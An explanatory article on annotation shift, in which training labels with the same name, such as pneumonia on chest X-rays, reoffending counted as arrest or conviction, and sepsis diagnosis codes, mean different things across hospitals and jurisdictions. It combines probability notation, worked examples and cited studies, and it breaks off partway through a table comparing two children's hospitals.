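# When a training label means different things in different places

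## What does it mean for one label to have several meanings?

Supervised machine learning trains a model on examples that each come with an answer, called a label. To build a program that finds pneumonia, a developer collects chest X-rays, each with a record of whether the patient had pneumonia, and trains the model to predict that record from the image. A single hospital, court or pool of paid raters rarely has enough examples, so developers combine labels from many of them and treat labels with the same name as equivalent, though often they are not. "Pneumonia" may mean a doctor's diagnosis in one collection and a phrase that software found in a radiology report in another. A model trained on both learns to predict two different things under one name. Tests may not reveal the problem, because the test labels usually come from the same sources as the training labels.

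Chest X-rays are an unusually clear example because several teams have labelled the same images. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, matched 18 findings across public collections and trained models on four of the largest, which together hold more than 200,000 X-rays. Other teams had relabelled some of the images in one collection, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The old and new labels for pneumonia hardly overlapped, with an F1 score of 10%. This score is 100% when two sets of labels mark the same images as positive and 0% when they have no positive image in common. Two of the relabelling efforts, one by Google and one for a Kaggle competition, agreed better on lung opacity, with a score of 73%. Every comparison was between labels for the same image, so differences between patients or scanners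 can't explain the disagreement.

Careless labelling could still explain the disagreement, but the models' uneven performance on new collections points towards a difference in meaning. Models for an enlarged heart or for fluid around the lungs worked well on collections they had not seen, while predictions for "infiltration" were reversed between the NIH images and a collection named PadChest. Cohen and colleagues argue that if only the images differed, one would not expect more than half of the findings to transfer well and the rest so erratically. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since a new scanner might well hide a faint shadow and leave an enlarged heart obvious. They advised naming each prediction after its training data, as in "NIH Pneumonia".

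Researchers still use these collections. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested two public models, trained on the collections CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, on images from the NIH. Both models scored below the minimum the team had set in advance. But the three collections differ both in their patients and in how they produced their labels, so we cannot tell from the low scores alone which difference caused them. Separating these possible causes requires some notation.

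### Input, construct, label and site

Let $X$ be the input, here the pixels of the X-ray. Let $C$ be the construct, the state or quantity that the label is meant to record, such as having a lung infection, having kidney injury or having reoffended. Let $Y$ be the label recorded in the database. Let $S$ be the site, a place or organisation with its own way of producing labels, such as a hospital, a court system or a pool of raters. The site's recording process links $C$ to $Y$. It includes who examines the patient, what they look for, when they write it down, and how software later processes the note.

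Developers see $X$, $Y$ and usually $S$, but almost never $C$. Survey researchers and psychologists have long had the same problem. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies these fields' approach to machine learning by treating every label as an imperfect measurement of a hidden true value.

Annotation shift is a difference between sites in how the same underlying state becomes a label. For two sites A and B,

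$$P(Y \mid C, S=A) \neq P(Y \mid C, S=B).$$

Take two patients in exactly the same condition, one at each site. If their chances of receiving the label differ, there is annotation shift.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) introduced the term "annotation shift". Its examples were health centres with slightly different annotation policies or grading scales, or with trainees labelling in one place and senior radiologists in another. It wrote the shift as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, so that the same image would tend to get a different label, but it used $Y$ sometimes for the disease and sometimes for the annotation. *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning* (Ianatchkova, 2026), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, gave the true state and the assigned label separate symbols and defined annotation shift as a change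 in the distribution of the assigned label given the true state. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) had already drawn the unobserved condition and the recorded label as separate variables, and had described "annotation disparities", in which different groups of patients receive labels by different criteria. It dealt with fairness between groups such as races or age bands, whereas the thesis compares institutions.

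### What a difference in labels can come from

A model trained at one site learns to estimate $P(Y \mid X, S)$, the chance that a case with this input gets the label there. By the law of total probability, one can work this out by going through every state the patient might be in:

$$P(Y \mid X, S) = \sum_c P(Y \mid C=c, X, S)\, P(C=c \mid X, S).$$

Now assume that the label depends on the input only through the construct and the site. Once the patient's true state is known, the pixels then add nothing to a prediction of what the hospital will write down, and $X$ drops out of the first factor:

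$$P(Y \mid X, S) = \sum_c P(Y \mid C=c, S)\, P(C=c \mid X, S).$$

(For a construct on a continuous scale, an integral replaces the sum.) The first factor is the recording process. The second is what the input reveals about the patient's state at that site, and Bayes' rule splits it again:

$$P(C=c \mid X, S) = \frac{P(X \mid C=c, S)\, P(C=c \mid S)}{P(X \mid S)}.$$

Three distributions can vary from site to site. A difference in $P(C \mid S)$, how common the construct is, is called prevalence shift. It can be large. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory and 447 of 449 in a third dataset, from iCAD. A difference in $P(X \mid C, S)$, how the same state appears in the input, is acquisition shift, and different scanners are the standard cause. A difference in $P(Y \mid C,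 S)$, how the same state is labeled, is annotation shift.

Any of the three can change $P(Y \mid X)$ by the same amount. Suppose that at one site 10% of patients have a disease, a certain appearance on the scan is nine times as common among the ill as among the well, and the hospital labels everyone correctly. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 9 gives even odds, so half of the patients with that appearance have the disease and get the label. At a second site, that share could be 75% for any of three reasons.

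| What differs at the second site | Patients with the disease | How much commoner the appearance is among the ill | Ill, given the appearance | Labelled ill, given the appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 9 times | 50% | 50% |
| Prevalence | 25% | 9 times | 75% | 75% |
| Acquisition | 10% | 27 times | 75% | 75% |
| Annotation: half of the well also get the label | 10% | 9 times | 50% | 75% |

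A model that learns to answer 75% gives the correct probability of disease in the prevalence and acquisition rows, but only the correct probability of the label in the annotation row. Someone who sees only this appearance and its labels cannot tell which row applies.

Concept shift is the common name for any difference in $P(Y \mid X)$ between sites, whatever the cause, so the name reveals little about why the sites differ, as the table shows. Usage also varies. Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) call a pure change in class proportions prior probability shift, but *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that such a change can also alter $P(Y \mid X)$.

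The causes matter because they need different remedies. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators try importance weighting, which gives more weight to the training patients who most resemble those at the new hospital, but it barely helps. They then find that the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the fix is to calibrate the measurements. If the hospitals had instead diagnosed sepsis differently, neither fix would have worked. For annotation shift, Castro and colleagues could suggest only calibrating the labels or redoing some of them, which is slow. People use "harmonisation" for any procedure that makes data or labels from different sites comparable, but harmonising images doesn't correct labels that follow different rules.

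Real sites usually differ in several ways at once. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 82 studies in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*. They list as an open problem the conditions under which researchers can reliably find mechanisms that stay stable when imaging protocols, annotation practices and disease patterns all change together.

### Where the formula needs care

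Removing $X$ from the first factor relies on an assumption about how people make labels. The assumption is plausible for a skin lesion whose label comes from a biopsy, because the laboratory result would stay the same if someone edited the photograph. It is much less plausible when a doctor looks at the photograph and writes "suspicious", because editing the photograph could change that label. Castro and colleagues use this thought experiment about editing the image to decide whether an image causes its label. If it does, blurring the picture can change the label even though the patient's disease is the same, so the first factor has to keep $X$.

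Ianatchkova's example of a radiologist and a new scanner shows how easily concept shift and annotation shift are confused. Suppose the same disease looks paler on the new machine, and the radiologist knows this and grades the disease as before. Then $P(Y \mid X)$ differs between the machines, because the same pale image gets a worse grade on the new one, but $P(Y \mid C)$ is unchanged. This is concept shift without annotation shift. If the radiologist fails to adjust, equally sick patients get milder grades on the new machine. That is annotation shift by the definition, even though the cause is technical and the grading policy hasn't changed.

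Random label noise is a separate matter. Chew and colleagues write the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the true value, $\beta_j$ the error that comes from a hard or ambiguous item, $\rho_i$ the annotator's own stable tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ the slips of a tired or distracted moment. Slips that are equally frequent everywhere leave $P(Y \mid C)$ the same at every site, however many there are, and taking several labels per item averages them out. A tendency that everyone at a site has in common behaves differently. Ten more opinions from a strict hospital are ten more strict opinions.

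The definition also includes differences in error rate, which have little to do with meaning. If one site makes more mistakes than another, its $P(Y \mid C)$ differs even if everybody at both sites understands the label the same way. A deeper problem is that the formula assumes all sites are recording the same construct. For tasks such as spotting hate speech, Chew and colleagues offer a second version of their model in which each annotator may have their own truth. Whether two groups are measuring one thing differently or measuring two things then depends partly on what we decide $C$ should be.

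What a label means can also change over time while the way it is recorded stays the same. This is a form of construct drift, a change from place to place or over time in what a label or a model's output measures. *When the Target Domain Changes* (2026), a paper on English tests for high-stakes decisions, describes a case in which people now write and speak with AI help, which has changed the skills they need, but the test tasks and marking rules still assume unaided work. Examiners can still agree with one another and scores can stay just as statistically reliable, but the same score is weaker evidence of how the candidate will cope.

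### Four forms of the problem

In the simplest case, two sites use different thresholds for the same label. Radiologists grade the severity of osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, and one site may call a hip arthritic from grade 2 while another starts at grade 1. The sites then disagree only about grade 1 hips, and the second site is always the one that calls them arthritic.

Sites may instead record different events under the same name. "Reoffended" can mean arrested in one place and convicted in another. Butler and colleagues describe how the definition of sepsis changed from one based on signs of inflammation (Sepsis-2) to one based on signs of failing organs (Sepsis-3). A patient can meet either definition without meeting the other, so moving a cut-off can't convert one into the other, and treating them as the same label produces both false positives and false negatives.

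Two sites can also agree on what counts as a case but differ in how likely a case is to be recorded. Jones and colleagues imagine a language model that assigns labels by reading radiology reports and was trained on far more English than Spanish text. Its labels would be less accurate at hospitals that write in Spanish. If the errors are mostly missed cases, the chance that a case is recorded, $P(Y=1 \mid C=1)$, falls at those hospitals, while a positive label remains as trustworthy as before. Someone who took the labels at face value would conclude that the disease is rarer there.

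In the last form, the datasets use different sets of categories. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on patients whose tumours fell into six subtypes and tested it on 987 patients whose labels allowed only five. Every prediction of the sixth subtype, claudin-low, therefore counted as an error. Excluding claudin-low from the possible predictions, without retraining, raised accuracy from 73.76% to 79.74%, and from 63.16% to 68.42% on a second group of 266 tumours. The mismatch accounted for about six percentage points of apparent error in the larger group.

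A missing category also changes what neighbouring labels mean. COVID-19 had no code of its own in the ICD-10 classification of diseases until April 2020. Hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome, so "pneumonia" in early 2020 included a disease that it had not included a year before. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that merging a class into its neighbour in this way did more damage than dropping it.

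### The two-hospital example

In an invented example of the threshold form, two hospitals, A and B, see statistically identical patients. The severity of their illness, $C$, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The input, $X$, measures severity perfectly, so $X = C$. Hospital A calls a patient ill when severity is 0 or more, and Hospital B does so when it is −0.7 or more. The numbers come from a simulation by Ianatchkova, who made the task harder by adding random error to the input.

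Half of a normal distribution lies above its mean, so A calls 50% of its patients ill. The share above −0.7 is 75.8%, so B calls 75.8% ill. The 25.8% of patients between the two thresholds would be labelled ill at B and well at A, and the other 74.2% would get the same label at either hospital. Prevalence and acquisition are identical by construction, so the whole disagreement comes from $P(Y \mid C, S)$.

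An administrator who saw only the two percentages would probably conclude that B treats sicker people. That would fit the figures exactly, because B would also call 75.8% of its patients ill if it used A's threshold and its patients were on average 0.7 more severe. Only the inputs can show whether B has sicker patients or a different threshold, since sicker patients would look different from A's.

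Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a label marks positive, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it marks negative. Both depend on who counts as a true case, and nothing in the example shows that either hospital's definition is the right one. If B's definition is the truth, A's label has a sensitivity of 66% (50 divided by 75.8) and a specificity of 100%. If A's definition is the truth, B's label has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 48%, because B marks negative only 24.2 of the 50 patients in every hundred whom A considers well.

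The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A model that outputs the patient's severity has an AUROC of 1 against both A's labels and B's, since at each hospital every patient called ill has higher severity than every patient called well.

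A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the label occurs. For example, about 70% of the patients it gives a 70% chance of having the label should have it. A model fitted perfectly to A's labels gives each patient a probability of 0 or 1 and is always right at A. At B, it gives a probability of 0 to the patients between the thresholds, all of whom B labels ill, so it predicts that 50% of patients will have the label when 75.8% do.

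## How do arrest and conviction differ as labels from one jurisdiction to another?

The two hospitals differ only in where they set a threshold, but criminal records can differ in many more ways, because an offence enters them only after a series of decisions by victims, police, prosecutors and courts. Researchers use these records to measure recidivism, a return to crime after a punishment or other contact with the justice system. Here the construct $C$ is a new offence within some period, and the label $Y$ is usually a new arrest, a new conviction or a return to prison. How often an offence leads to a label, $P(Y \mid C, S)$, depends on how each jurisdiction handles the decisions that follow it.

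### From offence to conviction

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) depicts the process as a funnel, with all crime at the top and prison sentences at the bottom. The police first have to learn of an offence, either from a report or by coming across it themselves, as they do with drug possession and drunk driving. They learn of fewer offences where victims distrust them or where there are fewer patrols.

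An officer who identifies an offender can make an arrest, issue a fine or citation, or give a warning. *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022), a review by the US National Academies, points out that citations and summonses do not count as arrests. A city that starts ticketing shoplifters instead of arresting them will record less recidivism, even if just as many people steal. Some jurisdictions require an arrest for domestic violence. States also differ in whom they divert out of the system instead of charging, such as young people or people with mental illnesses, according to *Recidivism* (Das and Butts, 2026).

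After an arrest, prosecutors decide whether to pursue the case, and may drop it if the evidence is weak or a witness won't cooperate. Most convictions of released prisoners come from guilty pleas, often to a different charge from the original one, so the offence on record may be more or less serious than what the person did. State databases lack the final outcome of about 30% of arrests, and some include minor offences that others leave out. If a researcher treats a missing outcome as "not convicted", a state with incomplete records will seem to have less recidivism.

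The US Bureau of Justice Statistics followed one group of people, released in 2012 from prisons in 34 states, and recorded several of these events. The National Academies give the results:

| Share with at least one | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 36.8% | 61.5% | 70.8% |
| New conviction (31 states) | 22.9% | 45.0% | 54.4% |
| Return to prison | 19.9% | 38.6% | 45.8% |

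This group's recidivism rate ranges from 20% to 71%, depending on the definition. The choice of event also changes comparisons between groups. Within five years, police had arrested 69.5% of the white former prisoners and 64.8% of those recorded as Asian or Native Hawaiian, a gap of about 5 percentage points. The conviction rates were 53.5% and 39.2%, a gap of about 14 points. The three states without conviction data may account for part of the difference between the two gaps.

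### Prison returns, follow-up periods and state borders

People on parole can be sent back to prison without a new conviction. Missing an appointment, failing a drug test or not paying a fee can be enough. These are called technical violations, but the name can be misleading because authorities also use them to send someone back for a new crime without a new trial. Of more than 265,000 technical violations recorded in California in 2003 and 2004, 65% involved conduct that allegedly broke the state's criminal law. Excluding all technical violations from a recidivism label would therefore miss many people who allegedly committed new crimes, but including them all would count people who committed none.

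The choice of label can change a study's conclusion. The National Academies describe work by Harding and colleagues (2017), who found that imprisonment had no effect on later convictions but did affect returns to prison. They traced the difference to technical violations. States also use different measures. Das and Butts cite 2022 figures showing that 32 of the 50 states used actual returns to prison as a key measure, and 29 included revocations of probation or parole that could lead to prison.

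The length of the follow-up matters about as much as the choice of event. The National Institute of Justice's *Measuring Recidivism* (2008), a web page with later updates, gives figures for some 400,000 state prisoners released in 2005. Police had arrested 68% of them within three years and 83% within nine. Of those who would have been labeled negative at three years, 47% were arrested in the next six. Convictions take longer than arrests, so a two-year window will include fewer of them where the courts are slow.

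Records can also miss offenses when people move between states. Many studies use the records of one state, and prison identification numbers usually work only within the state that issued them, so someone who leaves and offends elsewhere looks law-abiding. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, by contrast, finds arrests in other states by searching FBI records. The problem probably matters most in small states and in cities near a border.

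Even when researchers measure the same event over the same period, the recidivism rate depends on whom they count. In 17 states, 39% of the people released in a typical year were back in prison within three years. Among everyone who had been in prison at some point during a longer period, the figure was 23%. People who return to prison repeatedly are also released repeatedly, so they make up a larger share of any one year's releases. This difference is a prevalence shift, and it can arise even if the police and courts treat every offence identically.

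Juvenile justice has all of these differences and some of its own. Siennick, Casey and colleagues (2023) report in *A Two-State Examination of Varied Measurement Strategies for Juvenile Reoffending* that state agencies follow young people for six months to four years. Some agencies stop counting when supervision ends, and some ignore contacts with the adult system, so the data may miss a 17-year-old's next offence if it happens after a birthday. Earlier studies of young people released from custody found recidivism rates from about 20% to about 75%, depending on the event counted and the follow-up period. Oregon counts one of the earliest events possible, a criminal referral, which is a police report to a juvenile department alleging an offence.

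### Mistaken arrests and missed offences

The criminologist Michael Maltz, in a 1984 book on recidivism, distinguished arrests in general from arrests that lead to a conviction. Researchers who count every arrest include some people who did nothing, while those who count only convictions leave out offenders whose cases failed. Das and Butts trace the concern about undercounting in official records back to Alfred Blumstein and Richard Larson in 1971. In the terms used for the two hospitals, a conviction label has higher specificity than an arrest label but lower sensitivity. How worthwhile this trade-off is depends on the place, as an invented example shows.

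In each of two hypothetical counties, A and B, 40% of the people released from prison reoffend. Police arrest half of the reoffenders in A and a quarter in B. In both counties, they also mistakenly arrest 2% of the people who do not reoffend. Courts convict 50% of the correctly arrested people in A and 90% in B. In both counties, they convict 10% of those arrested by mistake.

| Of 10,000 people released | County A | County B |
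|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Reoffenders arrested | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Others arrested by mistake | 120 | 120 |
| **Arrest rate** | **21.2%** | **11.2%** |
| Reoffenders convicted | 1,000 | 900 |
| Others convicted by mistake | 12 | 12 |
| **Conviction rate** | **10.1%** | **9.1%** |

Switching from arrests to convictions removes 108 false positives in each county, but it also removes 1,000 true positives in A and only 100 in B. A researcher in B could therefore reasonably prefer convictions and a researcher in A prefer arrests, even if they agreed about how bad each kind of error is.

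A's police find twice as many offenders as B's, but A's courts convict a much smaller share of them. The conviction rates therefore end up only one percentage point apart, and someone comparing them would probably conclude that the two counties work in much the same way. If A's courts started convicting at B's rate, A's conviction rate would rise from 10.1% to 18.1% with no change in crime. The offenders missing from the conviction records also differ. In A, a third of them had been arrested but not convicted, so their absence may depend on things like witnesses and lawyers. In B, the police never arrested 97% of them, so their absence depends mostly on who gets caught.

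If a developer combines arrest records from A with conviction records from B and labels both "reoffended", people from A will seem 2.3 times as likely to reoffend as people from B, although the true rates are equal. A model given the county, or a feature that reveals it such as a postcode, will learn this false difference. A model without this information will predict about 15% on average if the counties contribute equally, which is below A's arrest rate, above B's conviction rate, and far below the 40% who reoffend.

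Using arrests from both counties would not solve the problem, because A's rate would still be 1.9 times B's. Convictions give similar rates here only because B's high conviction rate nearly cancels out its low arrest rate.

### How much arrest rates vary in practice

Real differences can be as large as those in the example. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. They kept only incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White, and calculated the share that led to an arrest. For simple assault, the least serious and by far the most common offence in the data, this share was below 35% in Arkansas but 79% in Delaware and 82% in Vermont. It was 26% in Memphis and 54% in and around Nashville, although both cities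 are in Tennessee and under the same criminal law.

Arrest rates also varied by type of offence. Averaged over the states, an arrest followed 73% of murders, 63% of aggravated assaults, 35% of robberies and 29% of rapes. A label of "any violent arrest" therefore misses a far larger share of rapes than of murders, and Fogliato and colleagues warn that risk tools trained on it may underestimate the danger from sex offenders.

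These are chances per offence, but a recidivism label covers every offence in the follow-up period. If each assault had an independent 26% chance of leading to an arrest, a person who committed three would have a 59% chance of at least one arrest, compared with 90% at Nashville's rate. For ten assaults, the chances would be 95% and almost 100%. The difference between the cities therefore matters most for people who offend only occasionally. This calculation probably makes the label look more accurate than it is for the most active offenders, because criminologists have found a small group who commit over a hundred crimes a year and have a low chance of arrest for each one.

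Differences in arrest rates between places can also look like differences between races. In Tennessee's data on simple assault, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates within Memphis and within the Nashville area. But 89% of the offenders in Memphis were Black, compared with 57% around Nashville, and Memphis police made far fewer arrests. When the two areas are combined, White offenders are 15 percentage points more likely to be arrested. Across the 16 states, White offenders had higher arrest rates for assault and robbery, and much of the gap came from low arrest rates in places with a larger share of Black offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less, but they could not determine from their data which explanation was right.

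Some agencies may fail to report incidents that end without an arrest, which would make those agencies look unusually effective. Part of the variation in arrest rates between places could therefore come from how police record crimes rather than how they solve them. The data also leave out offences the police never hear about. According to a national survey for 2019, police heard about only around two in five violent victimisations. The true chance of arrest per offence is probably lower than these rates everywhere, and the gap may vary from place to place.

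### What happens to risk scores and predictions

Zilka and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how uneven enforcement affects risk scores. They used four existing tools to score 10,000 people in the court records of Harris County, Texas. Among people of the same sex, age band and arrest record, Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 points higher than White people, with each tool's full range set to 100 points. The comparison assumes that people with equal arrest records have committed equal numbers of offences, so this apparently small difference may be misleading.

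To relax that assumption, the team estimated an arrest rate for each offence and demographic group from two national surveys, one on self-reported drug use and drunk driving and the other on crimes against respondents. Dividing the number of arrests by the arrest rate gives an estimate of the number of offences, so 50 arrests at a rate of 10% would imply 500 offences. The team assigned the offences without arrests at random within each group, giving more to people with earlier arrests. When it compared people with the same simulated offending, the gap between Black and White people grew to between 4.5 and 11 points. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, people in that group build up longer records, and the tools give them higher scores.

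The size of this gap depends on applying national arrest rates to a single county and on guesses about who committed the unseen offences. The Black–White gap remained when the team varied those guesses, but the results for Hispanic people were unstable. The surveys also showed higher arrest rates for Black and Hispanic men than for White men for drug offences and drunk driving, the reverse of what Fogliato and colleagues found for assault and robbery, so no single correction for race could work for both sets of offences.

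The choice of event can also change what seems to predict reoffending. Caudill and Trulson (2023), in *Comparing Official Measures of Recidivism in Juvenile Justice*, compared official definitions using data on young offenders in a large southern state. The definitions gave significantly different hazards (the rate over time at which people who have not yet reoffended do so) and changed how strongly recidivism was related to its predictors. Siennick, Pupo and colleagues (2024), in *Does Measurement Matter?*, studied 14,537 terms of probation in Florida. The predictors were more strongly related to being placed in custody than to a referral or a court finding of guilt, but the same predictors were significant, and in the same direction, for every definition. Any of these labels might therefore be enough for listing risk factors, but a model that outputs probabilities also needs the strength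 of each relation, which did depend on the label.

In *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) trained recidivism models in one place and tested them in another where the label was different. The label for Broward County, Florida, was any new charge, while for Kentucky it was a new charge that led to a conviction. Within two years, 45.5% of people in the Broward data had a positive label, compared with 20.4% in Kentucky. Standard models trained in Kentucky and tested on general recidivism in Broward had an AUROC 0.035 to 0.06 lower than models trained in Broward. For models trained in Broward and tested in Kentucky, AUROC was 0.05 to 0.09 lower than for models trained in Kentucky, and up to 0.12 lower for some simpler models.

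Wang and colleagues say that the labels may explain some of the discrepancy, but the two places also differ in their laws, prosecutors and populations. Recidivism peaked among people in their early to mid-30s in Kentucky and before age 30 in Broward. The Broward data covered fewer than 2,000 people and the Kentucky data about 250,000, which could by itself explain why models trained in Broward did worse.

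The rates for particular crimes don't settle the question either. Violent recidivism was six times as common in the Broward data as in Kentucky's, while drug recidivism was almost equally common. Perhaps violent charges end in conviction less often than drug charges, so counting only convictions removes more of them, or perhaps Broward has more violence. A better test would label the same Kentucky defendants twice, once by any new charge and once by convictions, and repeat the transfer with each. Population, law and sample size would stay fixed, so any change in the loss would come from the label.

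### Should the label be arrest or conviction?

Risk tools for courts usually predict a new arrest within a fixed period, a new arrest for a violent offence, or a failure to appear in court. Wang and colleagues call one score in the widely used Public Safety Assessment "New Criminal Activity". Three years later, Zilka and colleagues call it "New Criminal Arrest", which is a better description. Britain has long used a tool built around reconviction instead. Das and Butts wrote in June 2026 that the use of risk tools was still growing, and repeated the standard advice to validate each tool locally. That advice is sensible, but a test that uses local arrests cannot show that arrests mean something different there. A tool tuned separately to the two invented counties would predict 21.2% in one and 11.2% in the other, and pass its test in both.

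The main argument for using arrest as the label is that it misses fewer offences than conviction. It is also available sooner, because there is no trial to wait for, and researchers can use fingerprints to link arrests across places. People's own reports of being arrested agree well with official records, though this only shows that the records are accurate about arrests. For violent crime, another argument is that police have less discretion over serious offences and the racial make-up of people arrested roughly matches what victims report. Fogliato and colleagues describe this argument but dispute it, because two groups can have similar arrest rates on average while the rates differ greatly between cities and offences, as they did in the 16 states.

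In *Arrests as Guilt* (2019), the legal scholar Anna Roberts argues against equating arrest with guilt. An arrest is an act of the police, not of the suspect, and requires only "probable cause". In a 1981 survey, judges put this standard at a probability of about 46% on average. Officers can also have reasons to arrest that have little to do with guilt, such as quotas, overtime pay for appearing in court, or the chance to seize property. Roberts cites an estimate that a third of arrests end in dismissal or acquittal. A tool that counts arrests may also unfairly hold people responsible for crimes they didn't commit.

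Much of this disagreement depends on how many of the people arrested but not convicted had actually offended, which can't be determined from the official totals. In county A, 2,120 arrests, 120 of them mistaken, led to 1,012 convictions. The totals would be the same if the police had arrested 1,000 reoffenders and 1,120 innocent people, and the courts had convicted 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. In the original version, using convictions as the label discards 1,000 correct arrests to remove 108 mistakes. In the new one, it discards 100 correct arrests to remove 1,008 mistakes, so conviction is clearly the better label for most purposes. The National Academies say that nobody knows which kind of error is the larger problem in real records. Finding out would require evidence about offending from outside the police and courts, such as confidential interviews, in which people forget,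 exaggerate and conceal.

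## How differently do hospitals record the same illness?

Hospitals can measure many illnesses directly. A blood test, for example, shows low sodium whether or not anyone reports it. But developers often take their labels from diagnosis codes instead, and a code, like a conviction, depends on a series of human decisions. The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for billing and statistics.

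### From the chart to the code

For *Barriers to data quality resulting from the process of coding health information*, Lucyk, Tang and Quan (2017) interviewed 28 people in Alberta, Canada, who turn patients' charts into codes. Doctors and nurses write notes during a patient's stay. After the patient leaves, clerks assemble the chart, and a coder reads it and chooses the codes. The coder generally needs a doctor's written diagnosis and may not work one out from test results. If a doctor notes a kidney filtration rate without naming the stage of the disease, the coder must enter "chronic kidney disease, unspecified", even if she knows which stage the rate indicates.

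American coders follow a similar rule. Under the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026), a provider's statement that the patient has a condition is enough for a code, whatever clinical criteria the provider used. A dietitian's note can support a code for a patient's body mass index, but a diagnosis of obesity must come from the provider responsible for the patient. Officially, then, a code records that somebody made a diagnosis. If the code is meant to measure the illness itself, the doctor's choice of words is part of how the illness gets recorded.

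For *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* (2023), Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues had doctors review the charts of 10,334 patients at ten German hospitals and compare them with the codes. They looked for severe sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Only about half of the patients who met the criteria had the word "sepsis" anywhere in their records. Of those patients, 62% had a matching code, compared with 8% of the patients whose records didn't contain the word. Overall, the codes identified 34% of the patients who met the criteria.

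The sensitivity ranged from 11% to 59% across the ten hospitals, although all of them worked under the same national payment system. Most were university hospitals that had volunteered through research networks, so the range across Germany as a whole may be different. When a code for severe sepsis was present, it was right 83% of the time, so most of the errors were missed cases. Of the patients with a code, 42% died in hospital, compared with 28% of all those who met the criteria on review, so the coded cases are not a random sample. A model trained on the codes would probably learn to find the sickest patients and the best-documented ones.

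### Money, time and custom

German hospitals often receive no extra payment for coding sepsis. Schwarzkopf and colleagues think this is probably why 38% of patients whose doctors had named sepsis had no code for it. Financial penalties can also reduce recorded cases. *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable* (2016) cites pneumonia in patients on ventilators, where quality measures and possible penalties led hospitals to apply the subjective criteria more strictly, causing misleading falls in recorded cases. In the paper's survey, intensive-care doctors given written cases varied widely in which patients they considered septic, so some of the disagreement arises before coding.

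Coders in Alberta also worked under time pressure, with a quota of about 25 charts a day. One estimated that up to 80% of charts arrived without the discharge summary, the doctor's final account of the stay, which some doctors took as long as a year to write. Coders were supposed to revisit a chart when the summary came, but the quota made this impractical, so some codes reflect what doctors suspected early on rather than what they eventually found.

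*Why is the data quality of hospital morbidity so heterogeneous?* (Santos, Pimenta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 162 coders in Portugal, where all coders are doctors. Nearly all read the discharge note, but only 53% used reports of diagnostic tests and 41% used nursing records. Two coders could code the same patient differently because they had read different documents. Most respondents (58%) thought that clinicians lacked the time to write in enough detail, and half agreed that a fall in the number of coders had contributed to delays. Three-quarters considered the coded data good enough for clinical research. Only about 11% of those invited replied, and the survey measured opinions rather than errors.

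Local custom and personal habit affect coding even where the official rules are the same. The software that Alberta's coders used gave "urosepsis" the same code as an ordinary urinary tract infection. A coordinator then learned that doctors used the word for sepsis that had started in the urinary tract. One site told its coders to record sepsis as the main diagnosis, while another told its coders to record a urinary infection unless the doctor had written the word "sepsis". Some secondary diagnoses are optional, and one coder, because she was "an avid non-smoker", always recorded a history of smoking.

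Coding habits also change over time. In *Sensitivity of ICD coding for sepsis in children* (2023), codes identified 53% of confirmed sepsis admissions in 2012 and 65% in 2015. If the true number of cases had stayed the same, the number identified by codes would still have risen by 23%.

### Two children's hospitals

Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, compared diagnosis codes with laboratory results for admissions to two hospitals between June 2018 and August 2022. They used 59,298 admissions at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto and 24,639 at Stanford's children's hospital in California. The patients were at least 28 days old and under 18, with almost the same mix of ages and sexes at both hospitals.

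The team chose seven conditions that a blood test can reveal. For each condition, it made one label from the diagnosis codes and four from the test results. One of the four marked any result beyond the hospital's own normal limit, and the other three used common thresholds for mild, moderate and severe cases. The table shows the share of admissions with a result beyond the local limit and the share with a diagnosis code. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio above 1 means the odds were higher at Stanford, after adjusting for age group and repeat admissions of the same child.

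| Condition | Abnormal result: SickKids | Abnormal result: Stanford | Odds ratio | Code: SickKids | Code: Stanford | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 7.7% | 9.2% | 1.3 | 0.3% | 4.6% | 15.1 |
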